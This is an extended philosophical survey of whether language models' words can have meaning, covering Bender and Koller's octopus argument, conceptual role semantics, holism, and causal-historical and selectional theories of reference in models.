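5. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to put a hand inside their coat. The listener works this out from the usual meaning of "Napoleon", the situation and a guess about what the photographer wants. Bender and Koller argue that a language model cannot learn even the usual meanings, because they think these too connect words to something outside language.

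Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot build the catapult, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

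In this argument, the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from several objects or help with a new practical problem. Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Chatbots have become much better at passing for people. Millière and Buckner report that they reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Chatbots also learn from far more text than the octopus, which had only overheard two people's conversations. Trillions of words of training text probably include many pages about bears and about weapons made from sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that a longer or more demanding test would still identify the machine. But we can no longer safely assume that a system which doesn't know what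 "stick" refers to will give useless advice about sticks.

A system that has only text still faces the coconut problem. It is less clear that this is a problem about meaning, since a blind engineer can't pick out the red cable by sight either but still understands a request for it. One possible difference, on Harnad's account, is that the engineer, unlike a text-only model, has learned many other words by touch, hearing and action. The engineer can use those words to understand "red", much as someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can understand "zebra".

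### What a learner could recover from true statements

Bender and Koller also asked whether a model could learn what programs mean if it were trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never ran a program or saw what one does. Critics pointed out that programmers leave clues in the code. For example, a file might contain the line "x = 3" and then "assert x == 3", which is an assertion, a claim that two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually write assertions that they expect to be true, so a model trained on enough of them might learn what the first line does. Ordinary language contains similar clues, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

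Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such clues could take an ideal learner. They gave it something better than a large pile of text, namely an oracle that correctly answers any question of this form:

Do expressions e and f have the same value in context c?

For each expression, the learner may ask the oracle finitely many questions and must then write down a code. The learner succeeds if the codes for any two expressions, together with a context, are enough to tell whether the expressions have the same value in that context, without consulting the oracle again.

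Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In a language of simple sums, for example, 2+6 is always 8. The learner can always succeed with such languages. To encode an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as the expression. The code is the position of the first string that does. For both 2+2 and 1+3, that string is "4", so they get the same code. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere on the list.

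This learner has learned which sums are equal, but not that a horse has 4 legs. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the things words refer to, a learner without access to those things lacks it. They ask only whether such a learner could reproduce the relations among meanings, in this case sameness of value.

Natural languages are not strongly transparent, and neither are most programming languages. The variable x can be 2 in one program and 5 in another, and "it" can refer to a plate or a storm. Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can fail on languages like these. In their example, each program contains a number n, which the learner can read, and a constant M, which the learner doesn't know. M may be any whole number or infinity, and is the same in every program. The program defines a function that returns True if n < M, and the learner has to work out when this function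 has the same value as the word "True".

If M is infinite, the oracle answers "same" for every n. Suppose the learner stops after asking about numbers up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M had been 1,001, so it writes down the same codes in both cases. But for n = 1,001, the function returns True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001, so the codes must be wrong in one of the two cases. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, because M could be the next number.

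The proof requires that n have no upper limit, as well as words whose value changes with context. If n could never exceed a million, the learner could find out all it needed about M with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Learners with access to the world can face the same difficulty. Someone who ran the programs with numbers up to 1,000 and watched the results couldn't tell whether M was 1,001 or infinity, unless they could look it up directly. Merrill and colleagues also require the learner to make no mistakes, which no human speaker could promise. They say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. They have shown that true statements don't guarantee a perfect grasp of a language in which words change their values, but text might still teach a learner as much about these relations as people know.

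### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue for a stronger conclusion on different grounds. They claim that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

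They think this holds for all words, even those with only one dictionary meaning. "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. People could adopt endlessly many conventions for any string of marks, so something has to connect the speaker to one set of them. The speaker doesn't have to think about this connection consciously. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal and to say "bat" because of a thought containing that concept.

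If an ant happens to trace the words "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand, it has not claimed anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same is true of a chatbot that produces text. They say readers give the text "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. This pretence can be useful. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, will take "bat" to mean the animal and learn something true.

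This argument does not depend on whether the system has had contact with bats, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can refer to things they know only from hearsay. It could therefore still work if Bender and Koller were wrong about what text can teach. But it needs good evidence that language models lack even unconscious intentions, and it is weaker on this point.

One of their reasons is that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whichever kind is meant. That is true only of the initial vector, which later layers adjust to the context, as the examples of "bank" and "May" showed. Another reason they give is that models process fragments of words, which often have no meaning of their own. Most letters have no meaning of their own either, yet people can read. Their remaining worry is that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to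 do that. This comes close to the redescription fallacy described earlier.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe an unconscious intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Sakata and colleagues found such connections when they swapped France for Germany in the internal states of language models. Their experiment doesn't settle whether those states were about the countries or only about how people use the countries' names.

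### Traces of the world in text

According to Millière and Buckner, Titus (2024) argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a case that seems to support this, in which a community's language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its texts have the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on English, so meaning seems to make no difference to the model.

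But the example works only because it holds the text fixed, and meaning affects the model through the text. A smoke alarm would go off without a fire if the smoke were the same, but it still responds to fires, because fires usually cause the smoke. If English speakers used "red" for the colour of a clear sky, they would write that the sky is red, and a model trained on their sentences would learn different statistics. So an explanation in terms of statistics doesn't rule out one in terms of meaning. Titus could still hold that the model responds only to the statistics, just as one could say that the alarm detects only smoke.

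A network can also learn about something that never appears in its data. Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one piece, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This counts against the general principle that a learner cannot learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.

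Othello is a favourable example, however, because a list of moves determines the whole position, whereas people's sentences about coconuts leave out most of what anyone would notice on picking one up. Later research also suggests that the network relies on many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent picture of the board.

Bender and Koller's claim is therefore too strong if it means that text carries no information about what words mean. A more modest version is still defensible. It holds that a learner can discover a great deal from text about how coconuts relate to ropes, mangos and palm trees, but that text never connects the word to the fruit. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues found no decisive reason to think either that future models could never understand language or that they would. Much depends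 on whether the connection between word and fruit is part of meaning. People who think meaning lies in the relations among concepts would say it isn't, at least for many words.

### Feedback, pictures and tools

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Most chatbots people use no longer fit this definition, because companies also train them on people's rankings of their replies. A rater who marks down the claim that Paris is in Italy is comparing the text with the world, so the training data contain more than form. Some philosophers, including Mollo and Millière, think this kind of training can give a model's internal states the function of representing facts.

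Defenders of the view that text alone cannot supply meaning can answer that a ranking carries very little information. It records which of two texts a person preferred, and the person may have been wrong about the facts or just liked the tone. If A had graded every message about catapults, the octopus would have learned to send better ones, but it still would not have encountered a coconut. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat human feedback as more training in which tokens to produce.

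Pictures make a bigger difference. The leading systems accept photographs, and a system that can tell a coconut from a mango in one can do something the octopus could not. Training on captioned pictures also resembles Harnad's proposal, in which a neural network learns to connect names with features of sensory input. Bender and Koller's argument does not cover such systems, and they allowed that language models might be an important part of a machine that really understands language.

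Harnad asks for more than this. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he distinguishes the usual Turing test, which a machine takes by exchanging text, from a robotic version. To pass the robotic test, a machine would have to perceive and act as well as people do, and its words would have to fit what it perceives and does. A program that labels photographs of coconuts has a small part of that ability, but it may never have had to find a coconut on a beach or open one.

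Tools let some systems act, but what this adds depends on the tool. A web search mostly returns more text. But a model that writes a Java program, runs it and reads the result gets what Bender and Koller's imaginary model lacked. It has access to the things words refer to, at least for words about programs.

None of these additions would satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye by itself. Pictures also reach a transformer as vectors, and in their view nothing in the vectors determines whether they represent words, images or the brain activity of a fish. But this is hard to reconcile with their claim that Sita means the animal because an internal state that corresponds to such animals leads her to say "bat". Suppose a robot could recognise bats on sight, and the state by which it recognised them led it to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to accept that the robot meant the animal, or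 explain what else Sita has that the robot lacks.

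## The view that meaning lies in the relations among concepts

Someone who has never held a coconut may still know that it is a fruit, that it grows on palm trees and that opening it takes a tool. According to conceptual role semantics, such links between concepts make up much or all of what a word means to a person. A model that learned enough of them from text could therefore understand "coconut" to some extent, even if it could not recognize one by sight. But no two people have exactly the same links, so defenders of the view have to explain how people can mean the same thing by a word.

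### How far a conceptual role extends

The philosopher Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defined a sentence's conceptual role as the part it plays in the reasoning and decisions that come between sensory input and behavior. A word's role is its contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it. Effects unrelated to meaning, such as newsprint leaving ink on a fish, are not part of a conceptual role.

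In Block's example, a thinker has the internal sentence "If Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". Here, "if" has its usual meaning because of how the sentence tends to affect the thinker's reasoning. When the thinker also believes that Felix is a cat, it leads them to conclude that he is an animal. When they believe that Felix is not an animal, it leads them to conclude that he is not a cat. When they wonder whether Felix is an animal, it prompts them to check whether he is a cat. This describes the meaning of "if" without mentioning anything that "if" refers to.

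Philosophers disagree about what a concept's role includes. For "red", the narrowest view counts only links to other concepts. Block also counts signals from the eyes and the movements that follow, but nothing outside the body. Gilbert Harman includes the red objects that people see and handle as well. Block calls his own roles "short-armed" and Harman's "long-armed".

In Putnam's story of the two worlds, two people who are exactly alike inside have the same short-armed role for "water", although one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. Block therefore treats meaning as having two factors, a role inside the head and a reference outside it. Harman has only one factor, a role that extends outside the body. Suppose a traveller from Earth lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, so he has to say that the role of "water"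 depends on what the traveller normally uses the word for, and not on the lake. Block suspects that his disagreement with Harman is only verbal, because the outer parts of Harman's roles look like a theory of reference. Neither of them thinks that links between words are enough for meaning.

### Words with nothing to point at

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill used conceptual roles to answer Bender and Koller. Piantadosi and Hill note that people understand "justice" without being able to point at it, and "perpetual motion machine" although there cannot be one.

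Even words for ordinary objects may depend less on reference than they seem to. A country could make postage stamps that were clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. Nobody has thought of all the possible stamps, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things the word refers to cannot determine the concept. People know roughly that a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people could tell at once that a stamp bought with a card was still a stamp.

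These examples show that a single word can be meaningful without an object of its own, but not that a whole vocabulary could be. "Perpetual motion machine" is made up of words for things people have seen, so Harnad could explain it the way he explains "zebra". "Justice" is harder to explain this way, but children may learn it partly from seeing how people share things out.

Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words, but treat it as one optional part of a word's role in thought, as colour is part of the concept of a strawberry but not of a contract. On their account, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people lacked part of the concept of water before they knew it was H2O. The word "water" already had a meaning before chemistry linked it to new concepts. Adding a camera to a language model would likewise enrich concepts that already had some meaning.

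If meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, then its architecture, training data and training goal don't reveal what it means by a word. One has to study the trained system. Piantadosi and Hill think a network can learn conceptual roles by predicting text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as someone can develop a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements because gravity produces those movements. They also cite a result from physics that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from measurements of only one of them. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training included no zinc ions.

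Such cases make it plausible that text could reveal conceptual roles, but experiments are needed to show whether a given model has learned them. Researchers were divided when Piantadosi and Hill were writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

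### If every link counts

Suppose Ann infers that something is dangerous from the fact that it is a tiger, and Ben doesn't. If this link is part of the meaning of "tiger", they mean different things by the word. They also mean different things by "dangerous", which is linked to "tiger" for Ann but not for Ben, and by every word whose role involves danger. Since any two people disagree about something, no two people would share any concept.

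Semantic holism is the view that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that it would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible. Ann and Ben could not even disagree about tigers, because when she said that tigers were dangerous and he denied it, they would be talking about different things. Fodor and Lepore took this as a reason to reject any theory that leads to holism.

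One possible solution is to count only some of the links. This works quite well for "and". Someone who believes two sentences can infer the sentence that joins them with "and", and from the joined sentence they can infer either part. Two people who follow these rules could share the concept exactly, whatever else they disagreed about. But it is hard to find such rules for "cat". Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, notes that if we keep only the links that seem true by definition, such as that cats are animals, and leave out facts such as that cats can probably purr, "cat" ends up with the same meaning as "dog". Block mentions other proposals, such as counting only the inferences that explain the rest of a word's use, but says that defenders of the theory don't agree on which inferences to count.

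Another answer is that people share a concept because they refer to the same thing. Fodor remarked that he and a blind version of himself would both have the concept of water, although one of them would lack all the links with sight. His explanation was that both concepts have the right connection to water. Block agrees that this is probably the main reason, and his two-factor theory can accept it, but a theory that counts only links between concepts cannot. Such a theory needs a third answer, that people's concepts are similar enough, and this requires some way of comparing them.

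### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of neural activity. A layer with three units, for example, gives each colour a position in a three-dimensional space. On his proposal, two concepts are similar in meaning if they have similar positions in the same space.

Fodor and Lepore asked when two people, or two networks, have the same space. Brains differ in their number of neurons and in how these are connected, and one cannot directly compare a point in three dimensions with a point in ten. Even if two networks both have three units, the first unit may respond to brightness in one and to redness in the other. To line up the dimensions, one would have to know which ones meant the same, which is what Churchland's proposal was supposed to explain.

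Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied that the dimensions did not need to be lined up. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), which they followed with a journal article in 2000, they compared the distances between points instead. Suppose one network has two units and represents red as (0, 0), orange as (0.3, 0) and yellow as (0.3, 0.4). The distance is 0.3 between red and orange, 0.4 between orange and yellow, and 0.5 between red and yellow. A second network has three units and represents the same colours as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.7). The corresponding distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The points look different, but the two lists of distances have a correlation of 1, so by this measure the networks represent the three colours in the same way. In general, m items give m(m − 1)/2 distances for each network. Shifting, rotating, mirroring or evenly stretching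 either space leaves the correlation unchanged.

Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs came from measurements of how strongly each sample reflected light at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they presented the samples in four ways:

- as 12 decimal numbers, one for each of 12 wavelengths
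- as the same readings in binary, which took 96 digits
- as a bump of activity across five units for each reading
- as the three digits of the sample's serial number

The serial numbers carried some information about colour, because the reds came first in the list, then the yellows, and so on. A second experiment used the decimal readings, now at 61 wavelengths, and a modified version of the serial numbers. It also varied the number of units in the middle layer, where the authors measured the distances.

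| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same input, different random starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and bump inputs with one another | above 0.8 |
| Same input, between 3 and 10 middle units | about 0.93 on average |
| Decimal readings and serial numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The number of units thus made little difference. The networks had not simply copied their inputs, since in the second experiment distances in the middle layer had average correlations of only 0.23 and 0.33 with distances between the inputs. These results are a good answer to the objection that networks with different dimensions cannot be compared.

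The results provide less evidence about creatures with different senses. The decimal and bump inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any training, which made networks trained on them more likely to agree. The serial numbers were a better test, and in the second experiment the correlation fell to 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. All the networks also learned to separate the same five groups, which tends to produce short distances within groups and longer ones between them, so some of the agreement came from the task.

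The method also requires knowing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they gave both networks the same samples. Neuroscientists now use a similar comparison to relate brain activity to behaviour and computer models. It is called representational similarity analysis, after a 2008 paper of that name by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini.

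Churchland used these results in 1998 to defend his proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, they meet the objection about differing networks. But Fodor and Lepore also objected in 1999 that a theory of meaning must explain what words denote and when sentences are true, and that it is unclear how similarity could do this. The distances between colour patterns cannot show whether the structure of a system's concepts could determine what those concepts are about.

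Holism also remains a problem. In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003), Calvo Garzón argued that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations do not deal with differences in what people know. Two people may know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, looks and characters, so their patterns of activity could be very different too. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned from the same set of colour samples, so the experiment did not test whether networks that had learned about different things would have similar patterns.

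### Whether similar concepts are enough

The best reason to demand identical meanings is that people can contradict each other. If Ann says that tigers are dangerous and Ben says that they are not, at least one of them is wrong, but only if they are talking about the same animals and the same property. If Ben's "tiger" merely means something similar, both could be right, as when one person says that a bank is steep and another, thinking of money, says that it isn't. Linking "tiger" to "stripes" can't be what makes their concepts similar, because this assumes that they share the concept of stripes.

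One argument for similarity is that it seems to be enough for ordinary communication. The two people who disagreed about sponges could still clear up a kitchen together. Block suggests replacing the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, just as some theories of belief replace "believes" and "doesn't believe" with degrees of confidence. Similarity can also explain why some ideas take work to understand. A modern chemist can follow eighteenth-century chemists who explained burning by a substance called phlogiston only after learning roughly how they reasoned with their terms.

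The two arguments are compatible if meaning has two factors, reference and role. Ann and Ben contradict each other because their words refer to the same animals and the same property, and they understand each other to the extent that those words play similar roles in their thinking. Similarity is therefore probably enough for most communication, but disagreement about the world also needs shared reference, which a theory that counts only internal roles cannot provide. A reader might learn a lot from a language model whose concepts were organised like their own, but it would still be an open question whether the model contradicted the reader when it produced "Tigers are not dangerous".

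### From statistics to inference

Even if roles are enough for meaning, a language model might not have learned them. Predicting which words come next is different from working out what a statement implies. People who write that there is a tiger in the garden seldom add that there is an animal in the garden, because readers already know this. The second statement is therefore an unlikely continuation of the first, even though the first implies it.

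In the philosopher Hartry Field's version of conceptual role semantics, roles consist of conditional probabilities, which express how confident someone would be in one sentence given another. A language model also computes conditional probabilities, but in pretraining these express how likely a piece of text is to come next, given the text before it.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner say the most serious problem for Piantadosi and Hill is that it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or merely simulate them. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerned similarity, for example that distances between word vectors match people's ratings. Millière and Buckner note that conceptual role semantics has traditionally required more, including sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. The vectors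 for "hot" and "cold" can be close together, but that closeness does not show that a model can infer from "the soup is hot" that the soup is not cold.

The strongest reply is that a role depends on what internal states do, however the system acquired them. Learning inferences that writers leave out also helps a model predict text. A story about a tiger may later mention "the animal", and a model will predict this better if it has a link from "tiger" to "animal". Researchers can test for such links by changing an internal state and observing the effects, as Sakata and colleagues did when they replaced France with Germany. Their mixed results suggest that some of the states they found play such a role and many do not. The evidence would be stronger if the same change to "Paris" also altered the model's answers about which language people speak there and which government they vote for. A model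 could pass this test without having seen Paris, since the test concerns only how its states affect one another.

Evidence that neural networks can combine what they have learned in new ways is mixed but has become stronger. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers trained on small artificial languages could use familiar words in new combinations almost perfectly, but failed almost completely when the test sentences had a new structure, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later researchers traced part of this failure to quirks of the tests and found that the networks did much better without them.

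No such experiment can settle another part of the objection, which is that an inference can be correct or incorrect, whereas a statistical link is only strong or weak. But this is a problem for conceptual roles in people, too. Block discusses someone who answers that 57 + 65 = 5. The person's actual inferences don't settle whether they mean addition and have made a mistake, or mean a different operation that gives 5 for these two numbers. One proposal is that a mistake is something the person is disposed to correct. If that is enough for people, it might also be enough for a model that reliably corrected its own errors.

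Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that even "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it. This is a hard case for them, because "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world. Some defenders of conceptual roles state the rules for "and" in terms of the form of sentences, and a system that has only text could follow such rules.

Block requires roles to connect the senses with behaviour, so on his account text is not enough for "cat". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference needs such connections, as when someone sees a cat and says "This is a cat", or hears a sentence and acts on it. A system that recognises cats in photographs has a link from input to word, and a robot that fetched a cat when asked would have a link from word to action. A text-only model has neither, so by Block's definition it could have at most part of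 the role that "cat" plays for people.

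## The view that meaning is reference, which a machine can inherit or learn

Whether a language model contradicts its reader when it produces "Tigers are not dangerous" depends on whether its word "tigers" refers to tigers. Some philosophers think it does, even if the model has never encountered a tiger and associates the word with different things than people do. On one version of this view, the model inherits the reference of its words from the people who wrote its training text. On another, its internal states come to refer to things through training.

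### How people refer to things they know little about

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued from examples that a name does not refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Someone who believes that Columbus was the first to realise that the earth is round has a false belief about Columbus, not a true one about some ancient Greek who fits the description better. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still ask when Feynman died, although thousands of people fit that description.

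Kripke proposed that names refer through a chain of use that starts with a baptism, for example when parents name a baby. The parents use the name with friends, who use it with other people, and so on. Someone who later picks up the name this way refers to the person the parents named, even if most of what the speaker believes about that person is wrong.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and knew only that both were large trees that lose their leaves. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people can tell the two apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. If he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, a botanist could have corrected him. What a speaker refers to depends here on other speakers, whereas in Putnam's story of the two worlds it depends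 on the liquid in the rivers.

According to Millière and Buckner, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use Kripke's arguments to show that a language model's words could refer to things. A person can refer to elms while knowing little about them or being wrong about them, and so could a model. The model needs to belong to a linguistic community whose words have the right history. By this reasoning, Bender and Koller's octopus might refer to coconuts, since it picked up the word from someone who had handled them.

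However, Putnam could at least recognise a tree, while the octopus could not recognise anything on the islands. If reference requires some minimal ability to recognise things, the octopus may lack it. It is also unclear what makes a machine part of a linguistic community. A parrot that says "elm" also learned the word from people, but few would count it as a speaker of English.

### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

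Kripke required that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, which might exclude the parrot. Without this condition, a family that named its cat Cleopatra would be talking about the queen whenever they used the cat's name, because they got the name from history books. Ostertag (2025) objects that it is unclear whether a language model can form such an intention. Millière and Buckner describe several replies, which differ in how much they require of the machine.

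For a language model's words to refer, Koch (2025) requires a certain kind of design but no mental states. Engineers build the model to reproduce the patterns in its training text, so its use of a name continues people's use of it. Kripke's condition was meant to ensure this continuity. Koch applies the argument to proper names and to words for natural kinds, such as "tiger".

An intention also selects one chain when several lead to the same word. In the training text, for example, "Cleopatra" can refer to the queen or to a cat named after her. A transformer might make this selection too, by adjusting each word's vector to its context. That would also give Koch an answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

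Pepp (2025) drops the requirement of an intention. She points out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and that children use language competently. In her view, mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a word's reference. This makes it easy for a machine to refer, but perhaps for a parrot as well, so we could infer very little from a word's reference about the abilities of whatever produced it.

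Borg (2025) separates what a word means from what its producer means by it. The word "elm" has a meaning in English, whoever uses it. A model's output can have this meaning if it has the right causal and historical links to the community of English speakers, to which the model defers. But Borg thinks the model lacks the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require. Her account can explain why a chatbot's sentence about bats differs from the one the ant traced in the sand. The ant's marks have no causal link to English speakers, whereas the chatbot's output exists only because people wrote about bats.

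Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call their similar view "bibliotechnism". They regard language models as a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from the human texts that went into it. This view works well for words in those texts, but models also seem to introduce new names. Suppose someone asks a model to draw a castle out of keyboard characters, and it labels one group of slashes "the Crooked Spire". Nobody has used this name for these slashes before, so no chain of use leads back from the name to an earlier speaker. The same problem arises whenever a model names new functions in a program it writes.

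Lederman and Mahowald try to solve this problem with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour. A model that keeps using "the Crooked Spire" for the same slashes might then count as intending to name them. Pepp suggests something more primitive, an ability to have a particular object in mind before putting it into words. A model might have this ability through processing its input and what it has already written. So these two accounts, which were among the least demanding for old words, require more of a machine when the words are new.

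### Five things people mean by "grounding"

A model whose words refer by inheritance might still have no internal states that refer to anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, final version published in 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about things in the world independently of how people interpret them. They do not claim that a model with such states would understand anything.

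Mollo and Millière think that the debate has suffered because researchers use "grounding" for five different relations:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "coconut" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Coconuts |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how coconuts look and feel, or of the movements for opening one |
| Relational | Other words, such as "fruit" and "palm" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes the word to mean |
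| Epistemic | Stored information about coconuts, for example in a database |

They count only referential grounding as basic, because the other four connect the word "coconut" to something that itself needs to be about coconuts, such as a database entry or the thoughts two people rely on when they agree on how to use the word. They allow one exception, for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences those words support.

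Harnad's solution is a form of sensorimotor grounding, since it attaches the word "horse" to a feature detector inside the system. Mollo and Millière object that this leaves unexplained what makes the detector a detector of horses. Harnad could answer that horses cause it to respond, but then this causal link connects the system to horses, and attaching the word to the detector only extends that connection to the word.

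### Carrying information and being selected to carry it

Mollo and Millière take their account of reference from theories that philosophers developed for animals. On these theories, an internal state refers to a thing only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Similarly, certain brain cells carry information about edges in a scene because edges usually cause them to fire. But almost everything carries information about its causes, so carrying information can't be enough for reference. Treating it as enough would also leave no room for mistakes. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state refers to whatever causes it, it refers to flies or bees, and the frog makes no mistake when it responds to a bee.

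Selection solves this problem. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but their function is to pump blood, because that helped earlier animals survive. Similarly, if frogs kept the state because it helped them catch flies, its function is to indicate flies, and a response to a bee is an error. Learning can select states during an animal's lifetime, much as evolution does over generations.

Language models can carry information about the world because people wrote the training text, and the world affected what they wrote. This connection is indirect, but people are also connected to many things only indirectly. Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which most people have never been near but can still think about because they learned about it from others.

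The harder question is what training selects a model's states for. In pretraining, on the face of it, states survive because they help predict text. Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human preferences can add a standard that concerns the world. Their simplest example uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers. Judges choose the more accurate answer in each pair. The standard error score for a pair is

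loss = −log σ( β [ log (p(A)/p₀(A)) − log (p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, p is the probability the model now gives an answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ is the one from word2vec, and the constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Suppose A names Canberra as the capital of Australia and B names Sydney. At first, the probabilities have not changed, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B reduces the loss to 0.22.

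Training therefore strengthens internal states that favour "Canberra". According to Mollo and Millière, these states persist because they carry information that makes answers accurate, so carrying it becomes their function. When the model names the wrong city, the state responsible has failed at its function, and the model has made a mistake about Australia as well as about text.

But Australia does not appear in the formula. The fact about its capital affects the loss only through the judges' choice, which creates a new version of the frog's problem. If all the judges believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training would select states that lead the model to repeat the mistake. Perhaps, then, the function of all these states is to track what judges believe, whether or not it is true.

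Mollo and Millière could reply that the engineers asked for accuracy. Millière and Buckner mention that an artificial system may get some of its functions from its designers' intentions, but then the system's meaning would depend on people again. A better reply is that judges who looked up the capital in an atlas chose "Canberra" because it is the capital, so the fact itself helps explain why the state survived. The argument is therefore more convincing for facts that judges checked than for claims they merely found plausible.

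The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection in 2024. He found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning could determine whether a model's states are about anything, since models are already impressive without it. Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having states that are about something, since even many simple animals have states that refer to things.

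They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone is sometimes enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Some of the network's states would then have the function of tracking the situation. They think this is most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

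If engineers set up a new network with random weights that happened to match a finished chatbot's exactly, it would give the same answers as the chatbot. But in Mollo and Millière's view, its states would not refer to anything, because no training had selected them. Here they disagree with Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that meaning depends on how a system's states relate to one another. If Mollo and Millière are right, we can't find out what a model's states are about by studying the finished model alone.

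### Why a camera or a body is neither necessary nor enough

If fine-tuning on text can meet both conditions, a model can refer to things without a camera or a body. Mollo and Millière also deny that having a camera or a body would be enough. Their example is CLIP, which is trained on pictures, but they see nothing in its training that selects states for tracking the world beyond the task of matching images with captions.

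This is hard to reconcile with their argument about pretraining. They think that predicting the next token, which is also a narrow task, can select states that track a situation because tracking it is an efficient way to do the task. A network can presumably also match photographs of coconuts with captions about them more efficiently by tracking whether the picture contains a coconut. If the argument works for text, it should work at least as well for captioned images.

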